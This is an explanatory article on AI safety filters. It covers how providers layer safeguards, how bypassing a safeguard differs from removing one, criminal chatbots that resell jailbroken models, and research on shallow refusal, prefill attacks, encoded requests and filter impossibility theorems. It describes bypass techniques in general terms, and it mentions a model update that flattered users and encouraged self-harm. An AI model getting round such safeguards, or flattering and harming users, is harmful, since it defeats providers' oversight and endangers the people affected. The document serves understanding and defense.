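# AI safety filters: how well they resist users, and how bypassing one differs from removing it

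## What keeps a deployed AI model from giving harmful answers

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. Most such models are large language models, programs that respond to typed requests with text and, increasingly, by acting on a computer. Companies that sell access to them, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, build some safeguards into the model and run others alongside it on their own servers. These companies worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the safeguards also cover subjects such as self-harm and violence.

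Users can get past these measures by bypassing a safeguard that is still in place, or by using a copy of a model that never had the safeguard or has had it removed. Which of these a user can do depends largely on where the safeguard sits. This is easiest to see by following one request through a commercial chatbot.

### One request, from account to log

Criminals want working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to break into the computer running it, and so do the testers whom companies pay to attack their own systems. Both groups may word their requests identically.

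The first check is on the account and can happen before the user types anything. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI announced software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards. Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, it disables an account that shows signs of belonging to a minor and restores it if the holder passes an age check.

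An account check can also loosen the safeguards. Under an arrangement called trusted access, OpenAI vets professional defenders of computer systems and gives those it approves a more permissive setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit on the ordinary setting and 92% on the setting for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, under which the model refuses a broader range of security questions. The provider makes all these rules, and a user can influence the outcome only through what the account shows, including its documents and history. An attacker may do this by using somebody else's login.

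For an ordinary account, the request next goes to a filter, or classifier, a separate and usually much smaller AI system that judges whether text looks harmful. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and on later Fable models, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that material the user never typed can therefore set them off.

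The response to a blocked request depends on its subject. A request for an exploit goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and answers in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice. Sensitive biology questions go to Opus 5 because, according to Anthropic, it cannot give a malicious user as much help. No model answers attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. Users can turn off the automatic handover, but the filter still blocks the message and the conversation stops there. Such interventions have not always been visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, amid criticism from AI researchers, decided to make Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models visible to users and apologized for striking the wrong balance.

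The provider can change a filter quickly and without changing the model behind it. After outside researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks and put it in front of the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier has a success rate of over 99% against that particular technique.

If the filter lets the exploit request through, the model receives it, usually along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider or from the business whose app the person is using. These instructions may include rules about what to decline. The model's own training then determines the response. Refusal training has made it likely to decline certain requests or help only with the harmless part. A developer can change this behavior by training the model again, but the user of a commercial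 chatbot can only try different wording.

More checks run while the model is answering. OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it computes a reply. When these suggest that the answer may turn harmful, the system stops showing text to the user until a second check of the content either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI also scans the messages in every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier flags those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model sorts the flagged responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. Claude's answers can also be blocked partway through, after the user has seen the beginning. OpenAI's image generator has the simplest setup, with one check on the text and pictures going in and another on the finished picture before anyone sees it.

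Developers use several layers because none is reliable alone, but the layers' failure rates multiply only if their failures are independent. If refusal training and the filter each miss one harmful request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their failures are independent. If they both miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its filters for this reason.

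The last layer is a review of stored conversations. It is needed because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI's systems pass suspicious accounts on for deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. The company may then watch the account more closely, move it to a stricter setting, suggest that its owner apply for trusted access, or ban it. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its grounds for a ban. A ban can prevent further harmful answers, but it cannot take back those the user already has. This kind of review needs logs, and some business customers pay for services on the understanding that the provider keeps none. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it therefore began to require that all traffic on models of that capability, including business customers' traffic,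 be kept for 30 days.

### Weights, and what a download contains

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts technical defenses by the stage at which they act. Defenses can screen the request, add instructions to the system prompt, train the model, intervene while it generates text, or screen the finished answer. Of these, only training changes the model itself.

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To produce a word, a computer turns the conversation so far into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights, using an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts the next word well. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, selected set of data.

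Refusal training is largely fine-tuning of this kind. The developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, which shifts the weights until the model is likely to refuse such requests. This learned tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, rather than in a list of forbidden subjects that somebody could read or edit.

A closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, runs only on servers that its provider controls. Users send text and get text back, but never receive the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run and alter the model.

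When the exploit request goes to a downloaded copy of a model, no company checks the user's account or keeps a log. Nothing screens the request or the answer unless the person running the model has installed something that does, and that person also controls the system prompt. Of the layers described in the previous section, only the refusal training remains, because it is in the weights. The person who holds the weights can fine-tune them again to make the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

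Anthropic's products show that the outer layers of protection are separate from the model. The company sells the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has the full set of safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted and is open only to a small group of vetted organizations. Xu and colleagues write that fine-tuning gives durable protection and adds little computation to each answer, but a developer has to repeat it for every new model. A filter that reads only text is not part of any model, so it can be used with any of them.

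Whether a model has filters around it depends more on who runs the copy than on whether its weights are open. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own website can add an account check and filters, so that its customers meet much the same safeguards as users of a closed model. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would get them without the filters. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra, restricts access to them, and monitors its systems for attempts to take weights out. After release, Anthropic could still put a new filter in front of Fable 5 for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded.

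### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A filter usually produces a score, in effect an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold the provider chooses. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in their scores because a criminal and a security tester can type the same sentence. Any threshold will therefore miss some harmful requests (false negatives) and block some harmless ones (false positives). Lowering it reduces false negatives but increases false positives. To reduce both, the provider needs a better filter or more information about who is asking, so Anthropic is working account trust signals into its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.

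Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a hypothetical filter receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. The same problem affects any filter that looks for something rare in ordinary traffic.

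Test results published by OpenAI also show both errors: answering requests that should be refused and refusing requests that should be allowed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards in place, using requests it had sorted into these two groups in advance.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
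| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

The newer system missed about half as many harmful requests and refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. This looks like the effect of a lower threshold for refusing, but that cannot be the only cause because the model and its refusal training also changed. Every miss also counts equally in these figures, although SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers that got through varied widely in risk.

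Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. It can adjust the width of this margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the company reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. When a request is blocked before any answer is given, it charges only in the categories where it finds false positives are rarest.

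### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Getting past a model's safeguards is usually called a "jailbreak", a term older than chatbots. It may come from tools for breaking out of a Unix "jail", the part of the file system to which an administrator could confine a program. The term became popular with the iPhone, when owners jailbroke their phones to remove Apple's restrictions and install software Apple had not approved.

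The word "jailbreak" is a little misleading for language models, because jailbreaking a phone removes its restrictions, while a jailbroken chatbot normally still has its filters and refusal training. The user has just found wording that gets past them. Anthropic uses the word in this sense, for unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. So do Xu and colleagues, who count a jailbreak as successful when the answer fulfils the attacker's original harmful request, however much the final wording disguised it. They exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model, although fine-tuning is closer to what iPhone owners did.

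Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Somebody who writes a web page or an email can therefore plant instructions in it, and a model that reads it on a user's behalf may follow them. Some job applicants, for example, have hidden white text in their résumés to get a good rating from screening software. OpenAI calls this kind of attack indirect injection, and also uses the term "prompt injection" for users' attempts to override a developer's instructions, which it calls direct injection. The indirect kind differs more from a jailbreak. A user who jailbreaks a model is trying to get something the provider has forbidden, whereas the user in an indirect injection may have asked for nothing improper and is often the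 person whom the planted text harms.

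## Bypassing a safeguard, removing it, and using a model without one

When somebody gets attack code out of a model whose developer forbids it, the case can be classified by whether the system that produced the code has a safeguard or ever had one. If the safeguard is still there, the user bypassed it. If it used to be there and is gone, somebody removed it. If the system never had one, the user was using a model without a safeguard.

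This test applies to each safeguard separately. A downloaded model may have refusal training but no filter. A user who gets it to answer through prompting has bypassed the refusal training, but is also using a model without a filter. Removal still counts as removal when someone else does it. Many people download models that a stranger has already altered, and the safeguard in those models was removed, because they refused such requests before that.

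| | Bypass | Removal | Unsafeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Only the requests | The weights, or the software around the model | Nothing |
| How long it lasts | On a provider's servers, until the provider closes the gap | As long as the altered copy exists | As long as somebody supplies the model or keeps a copy |
| Kinds of request it opens | Anything from one question to a whole class | Most or all of what the safeguard covered | All that the safeguard would have covered |
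| Can the provider see it? | Yes, on its own servers, if it checks the traffic | Not on other people's computers | Only if it hosts the model |
| Can the provider repair it? | Yes, on its own servers | Not in copies that others hold | It can change or withdraw a hosted model, but not a downloaded one |
| Skill and access needed | An account and a trick that works; finding new tricks takes skill | The weights, or control of the software; ready-made tools have cut the skill needed | Access to the model |
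| Do answers get worse? | Sometimes, and the model may still refuse | Not if only a filter goes; changing the weights can do damage | No, though the model may be a weak one to begin with |

Several of these entries depend on whose computer the model runs on. Bypassing a downloaded model's safeguards is about as private and permanent as removing them, since no company monitors the conversation or can change the copy. Bypass and removal differ most when the bypass happens on a provider's servers and the removal on the user's own machine, but many real cases fall somewhere in between.

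### Cases that are harder to sort

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with open weights in 2022, came with a separate checker that examined each finished picture and blacked out those it classified as sexual. The owner of a copy could switch the checker off. This counts as removing a safeguard, even though the generator's weights stayed the same, because the checker was part of the system that produced the pictures. A user who left the checker on and generated a sexual picture it failed to recognize would have bypassed it. The generator had no refusal training, so switching off the checker left no other safeguard to bypass.

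*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as valuable to release with an open-weight model, but trivial for anyone who has the model to disable. Such filters mainly protect people who want them, such as a teacher who doesn't want nude images to appear on the classroom screen.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers by uploading training examples, without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have undermined models' safeguards this way. If the refusal training no longer works in the customer's version, the customer has removed that safeguard. But the company still runs the altered version on its own computers, so it can filter what goes in and out or delete the version entirely. This makes the removal easier to repair than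 a bypass of a downloaded model. The test gives no clear result when fine-tuning only weakens the model's tendency to refuse, because the customer has removed part of the safeguard and still has to bypass the rest.

Stealing a closed model's weights removes the provider's filters and account checks, but the thief still has to bypass the model's refusal training or train it away. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on the most advanced models by the hacking groups and influence operations it tracks.

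Google saw many attempts to copy the abilities of its Gemini models through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to prompts and training another model on them. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. The new model has only the safeguards its maker builds into it, plus any tendency to refuse that it gained from the copied answers. If its maker builds none, the new model is unsafeguarded, however well protected the original was.

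A user who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking parts can also send each part to a different model. In September 2025, Google found a simpler, related case: malware that sent Gemini a fixed programming request and ran the returned code as one stage of an attack. Google's analysts thought that someone who saw the request without its context would be unlikely to call it malicious. This is a bypass by the test, because the safeguards were all in place. It is an unusual one because no single answer breaks a rule, so the provider has no faulty answer to train against. If the parts go to several companies, none of them has a log of the whole project.

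Sometimes the provider removes the safeguard. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, discusses xAI's changes to its chatbot Grok in early 2026, after which ordinary users could make sexualized images of real people without their consent. This counts as removal, and the provider can both make and reverse such a change for all users at once. If xAI had launched a separate product with looser rules from the start, as Anthropic did for vetted organizations with Mythos 5, that product would count as an unsafeguarded model instead.

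Hughes and colleagues also found a forum seller who, in 2023, charged $1 for a fake nude and $75 for 90. They take this trade as a sign that safeguards were stopping most people from making such images themselves, and suggest tracking prices to see how well safeguards work. That seems reasonable for detecting large changes in how well they work, though prices also move with demand and the number of sellers.

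### Criminal chatbots, and what is inside them

Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums have offered subscriptions to chatbots that will supposedly help with any crime. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, one of the first well-known examples appeared in July 2023, and its creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open-weight model on malware. If so, it was an altered model, but sellers' claims in this market are unreliable.

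*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to find out what the chatbots were. The researchers went through 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, identified 14 services, and tried to get hold of them. Three sellers took payment and never delivered, including one that received about $28,000 from customers in under two months. The researchers ended up with nine working services and 198 similar free chatbots on two public hosting sites.

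Some services came as source code, which showed the model they used. For others, the researchers examined network traffic or the page that hosted the chatbot. The models behind three services were still unclear, so the researchers trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models and used it to identify which model had most likely produced each service's answers. The services mainly used one of two methods. Some sent customers' requests to a commercial model, usually OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and added text meant to get past its refusals. Others used what Lin and colleagues call "uncensored" models, which didn't need the added text.

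The word "uncensored" covers different cases here. One service used a variant of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that somebody had trained to answer freely. Three others used two older closed models that ran on OpenAI's servers and, by this account, wrote malicious code when simply asked. These two models lacked refusal training, but OpenAI still controlled them, and all three services stopped working when it retired both models in January 2024. The Llama-based service was still running two months later, as were three services that relied on bypasses.

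Lin and colleagues also measured how well the services worked, by giving each of them the same malicious requests three times. For requests for malicious code, the results show what a bypass and an altered model each cost the user:

| Service | Answers that contained code | Answers whose code compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 variant | 90% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 behind a bypass, best service | 78% | 67% |
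| GPT-3.5 behind a bypass, worst service | 14% | 5% |

The Llama variant nearly always produced code, but most of it was broken. GPT-3.5 wrote better code, but it still had its refusal training, which blocked many requests when the bypass was poor. These models are now very old, and code that compiles may still do nothing useful. When the researchers tried the services' exploits on the software they were supposed to attack, none worked.

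More recent research has often found ordinary commercial models inside products advertised as independent. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around sellers of commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced one chatbot from hacking forums to Grok and another to Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

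The best-documented example, Xanthorox, cost $300 a month. Its developer advertised it as a custom AI that ran on private servers and depended on no other company. SC Media pointed out at the time that, if this was true, the service would be harder to detect and take down than one that resold a jailbroken ChatGPT. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* and found that it wrote good malicious code but had no internet access and did not know about fairly recent software flaws.

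The chatbot's standing instructions, which told it at length to ignore every rule and moral limit, puzzled the testers. A developer who really had built their own model would not need to instruct it to ignore its safeguards. When the testers asked the chatbot what it was, it identified itself as Gemini and described extra training that seemed aimed mostly at suppressing refusals and giving it a flirtatious personality. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but Google confirmed that the service had been using its models and later disabled the accounts behind it. Google's analysts found several commercial products in the system but do not mention fine-tuning. If Sancho and colleagues are right about the fine-tuning, the developer had partly removed Gemini's refusal training on Google's own servers and was using the standing instructions to bypass what remained.

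This happened again in August 2026, at a much lower price. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a chatbot, sold openly on the web from $12.99 a month, whose code showed that it ran on Grok. The sellers promised "no filters, no guardrails" but had no model or infrastructure of their own, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). Sellers evidently think customers care about the difference between bypassing a model's safeguards and using a model that needs no bypass. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos discovered another subscription with the same sales pitch.

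Some services also sell open-weight models, which don't always match what was advertised. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia studied the leaked source code of one service. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), they found an open Mistral model with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. It answered from public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised virus-writing feature did not exist. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid. On this evidence, nobody had removed a safeguard, and it is doubtful that anybody had bypassed one, since the service only repeated public information.

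Other services do run on models that refuse very little. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications, built on "uncensored" open-weight models, for uses such as erotic role-play and writing malicious code. They also found experienced forum users giving newcomers scripts for building a cheap substitute for the paid criminal chatbots.

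The same study counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but not all of them had safeguards removed. The count includes models that somebody altered to stop them refusing, and also base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no refusal training. The most downloaded, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model that its developer released without any moderation.

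A buyer is unlikely to find out which kind of service they are paying for. Researchers needed source code, network traffic or the provider's records to tell, and a chatbot's own answer is unreliable if it has been instructed to lie. Rapid7, another security company, describes many of these services as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded. The buyer's mistake can matter a lot to the police, because someone who believes they are typing plans into a private machine may be sending them to Google.

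### If the harmful text is the same, why does it matter?

A person who loses their savings to a phishing email has no reason to care whether its author bypassed a safeguard, removed one, or used a model that never had one, because the email could be identical in each case. One might conclude that all that matters is whether people can get the text.

This holds for misuse that needs only a single answer, but most crime of this sort is a continuing business, and a criminal who depends on a model needs it to keep working. Whether it does depends on the provider's ability to notice the misuse and act on it.

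The best evidence on how long bypasses last comes from Hughes and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and closely read a sample of about 3,200 threads. They found that talk of purpose-built criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024 and users had largely moved to jailbreaking mainstream models. Since late 2024, those users have complained that jailbreaks are hard to find and usually work for only a few days or a week. Some have turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, where well-known jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model. These models are weaker and slower, and they need expensive hardware. When the researchers looked again at posts up to July 2026, they found that jailbreaks were becoming more elaborate as companies blocked the simpler ones.

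People trying to misuse these models must choose between a better model that may start refusing their requests and a worse one that won't, so the distinction between bypassing a safeguard and using a model without one matters in practice. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards create useful friction even when people can get around them. Their evidence is strongest for unskilled offenders who ask for help in public. They acknowledge that successful users may not post, and a capable group with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

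Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. If that lag holds, a criminal who can wait about a year will be able to run a model as good at these tasks as today's closed models, on a machine that no provider controls.

Visibility matters because a provider that notices misuse learns who is doing it. Google watched one hacking group use Gemini to look for particular email accounts, and soon afterwards saw the group attack those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defense sector. Google then disabled the group's accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such warning. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that a downloaded copy does not need an internet connection.

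Monitoring by a model's provider also limits what a reseller can offer. Sancho and colleagues suspect that the $300 chatbot lacked internet access because Google might have noticed it visiting malicious sites. But monitoring doesn't always reveal who is using a model. Google describes a black market in stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a company's model. Requests a criminal makes with a stolen key appear under somebody else's account.

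The largest difference is in whether the provider can repair the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same if someone found a fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading about three million times a month. The GPT-4o problems were ordinary faults rather than bypasses, but a provider needs the same control over the running copy to fix a bypass.

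The objection does hold when one answer is enough. If somebody needs a single piece of information to hurt people, or wants one fake nude of a classmate, it helps little that the provider can close the gap next week. The objection also holds when a provider could act but doesn't, because the bypass can then last as long as a removal. xAI's rules forbid both jailbreaking Grok and reselling its answers, but when SiliconANGLE covered the $12.99 chatbot in August 2026, xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind it.

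Much criminal use of AI never triggers a safeguard. Hughes and colleagues found that the forum users who benefited most from AI already knew how to program, and mainly used mainstream chatbots for ordinary coding. They didn't need a jailbreak or an altered model, because every provider wants its model to answer requests like fixing a broken script.

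## Why safeguards that are still in place can fail

A safeguard that a user bypasses is still working as its developers built it. The causes of the failure therefore lie in what refusal training teaches a model and what a filter can detect. Researchers are still working out these causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them "insufficiently understood" and treats the best-known explanation as a hypothesis.

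### Refusal competes with the rest of the training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes for these failures. One is that developers train a model towards several goals at once, such as predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Training also penalizes refusals of harmless instructions, since a chatbot that refused everything would be useless. Most requests trigger only the tendency to comply or only the tendency to refuse. When a request triggers both, the response depends on which is stronger for that wording. A larger model trained the same way has the same conflict, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards.

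The other cause is that refusal training uses a far smaller and narrower set of examples than the rest of a model's training, so a model can understand kinds of input that none of its refusal examples resembled. Wei and colleagues saw this when they compared two OpenAI models on requests written in an unusual form. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand them. The more capable GPT-4 could, so it answered some harmful requests that it refused when they were written in plain English.

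Training a model against known tricks helps only with those tricks. Anthropic had apparently trained an early version of Claude to resist one popular family of tricks, and the model refused every example from that family that Wei and colleagues tried, but other tricks still worked. It also refused a harmless request written in the style of the tricks it had learned to resist.

These models are now very old, and Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the companies had trained them, so their evidence was indirect. Newer research supports the second cause in particular. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training still generalizes less widely than a model's abilities. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests of two versions of a small model, each with extra safety training. Both refused every harmful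 request stated outright, but when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces of text, 18% of one version's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

Broader refusal training should help with this second problem, but it does not remove the conflict between goals. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into a model from the start of its training, instead of adding refusals at the end.

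### The first words of an answer

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 330 harmful requests, it began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

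The base version of Llama 2 has had no refusal training, but starting its answers with a refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. People who begin by declining a request rarely go on to help with it, and the base model had learned this pattern from ordinary text.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Refusal training can therefore push this product close to zero by making only the first token very unlikely, even if the rest would still be very likely to follow it. The usual training doesn't correct this. Example answers written by people don't start with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. When developers instead reward or penalize the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized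 for what it would have written after a harmful first token.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training Llama 2 on those unnatural examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Before this training, the model continued 42% to 57% of harmful answers that had already been started. Afterwards it continued 3% to 5%, and the quality of its ordinary answers hardly changed.

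Later tests suggest that such training mostly moves the weak point further into the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model with this training refused only about half the time once a harmful answer was 500 tokens long. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which they class as strongly trained in this respect, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found the same dependence on opening words in every recent open-weight model they tested, although some models that reason before answering were more resistant.

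Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' internal signals still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones long after the models had stopped refusing. A simple classifier could detect this difference with over 99.5% accuracy using the signals at the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Inserting that marker partway through an answer often made the model refuse, and brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%. The model evidently had the information it needed to refuse, but its training had tied refusal too closely to the start of an answer.

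Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so this result is weak evidence about Anthropic's current models. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes refusal in current language models as shallow. It proposes keeping the decision whether to refuse near the start of the response, and improving it by training the model to write a short assessment of the request before answering.

### What a filter can and cannot see

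Providers keep filters small because a filter has to check every message. Wei and colleagues argue that small size is itself a weakness, because a filter cannot flag what it cannot understand. They think safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model. This is expensive, and it leaves open who would check a filter that capable.

In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that a small classifier can have trouble with disguised harmful requests. Their classifier read the internal signals of models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion weights. It reliably separated ordinary tasks from openly harmful requests, but it rated most disguised requests as uncertain and some as harmless. Fang and colleagues therefore had a second, specially trained model answer whatever the classifier let through. Without that model, the success rate of one group of attacks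 rose from 3–6% to 38–43%.

Timing may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose near-perfect classifier also read internal signals. They found that the signals for harmful and harmless requests were hard to tell apart before the answer began, and became clearer as the model wrote. A filter that judges only the request therefore has less information than one that can follow the answer. But if a filter waits until the answer is finished, the user may already have read it.

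Many filters judge each message separately, so they miss harm that is clear only from the rest of the conversation. Some newer filters read the whole conversation, but they can still miss a harmful project that a user splits across several conversations or AI providers.

Some information is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Criminals and security testers, for example, both ask for the same exploit. Making a filter better at interpreting requests does not solve this problem, because the text of such a request doesn't include what the person wants the code for.

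### What theory rules out

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. Their theorems are correct under their assumptions, but how much the theorems matter for a real chatbot depends on how closely it fits those assumptions.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered filters that judge text by its meaning. The provider picks a set of permitted texts, and the filter passes those and replaces everything else with something permitted, such as a refusal. They first considered filtering computer programs. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So if a program is permitted only when it does nothing harmful, no filter can be right about every program a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes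 unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers.

They therefore added a result for answers of limited length, which rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- A harmful text is still harmful in code if the reader can decode it.
- The filter does not know which code the reader has.

Any permitted answer could then be a prohibited text in some code. A filter that followed these assumptions consistently would have to permit everything or prohibit everything. This standard is very strict. Even a weather report counts as harmful, because somebody might have agreed on a code that gives it another meaning. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result does not cover filters that read the request together with the answer, and they did not consider filters that use the model's internal signals.

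Their argument about harmful wholes built from permitted parts is closer to ordinary use. It assumes that the user knows how the parts fit together and can ask for each in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one text at a time then never receives the harmful whole, however the provider defines what is permitted. The argument's weakness is that the user may already need to know a great deal. For instance, a user could request a harmful text one letter at a time, but someone who knows which letters to request doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

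Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a filter can catch every harmful request if it is much faster than the model. They assume that the filter cannot see the model's weights and has to let varied, innocent requests through. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. Theirs requires calculating

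r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Whoever chose the primes can use them to shorten the calculation. Anyone else has to square r again and again, t times in a row.

Ball and colleagues prove that there could be a model for which no filter with less computing time works. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell this request from a harmless one.

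This proves that such models are possible, but not that any company sells one. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody used them. They cite a 2016 attack on software on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million.

They prove a similar theorem for filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter is slower than the model. But the theorem applies only when it is hard to tell from an answer whether the answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain kinds of customers. If the harm is easy to recognize, as it would be in plain instructions for a weapon, they agree that a filter is easy to build. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, is true if "safe" means a guarantee against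 every possible request, but it doesn't imply that filters do little against the requests people actually send.

Neither group estimates how many attempts or how much skill a bypass takes in practice, or how long a working method lasts. Their theorems would hold equally for a filter that fails once in a million attempts and for one that fails every other time. Antivirus software is subject to the same theoretical limit on judging programs, and it still stops a lot of malware.

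### An audit of six defenses

Some defenses come with mathematical guarantees. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defenses that examine or alter what users send. They ran six open-weight models on their own workstation, without a provider's filters, and collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Before looking at the results, which came to 13,800 records, they wrote down what each defense assumes about attacks and predicted what would happen if the assumption were false.

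Five of the defenses faced single requests:

| Defense | What it does | What it assumes about attacks | Average success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Makes ten copies with random character changes and takes a majority vote | A few changed characters break them | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks the rest | The trick is a short string at the end | 13.2% |
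| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Blanks out 30% of the text, has the model fill it in, and takes a vote | Filling in the gaps removes the trick | 10.7% |
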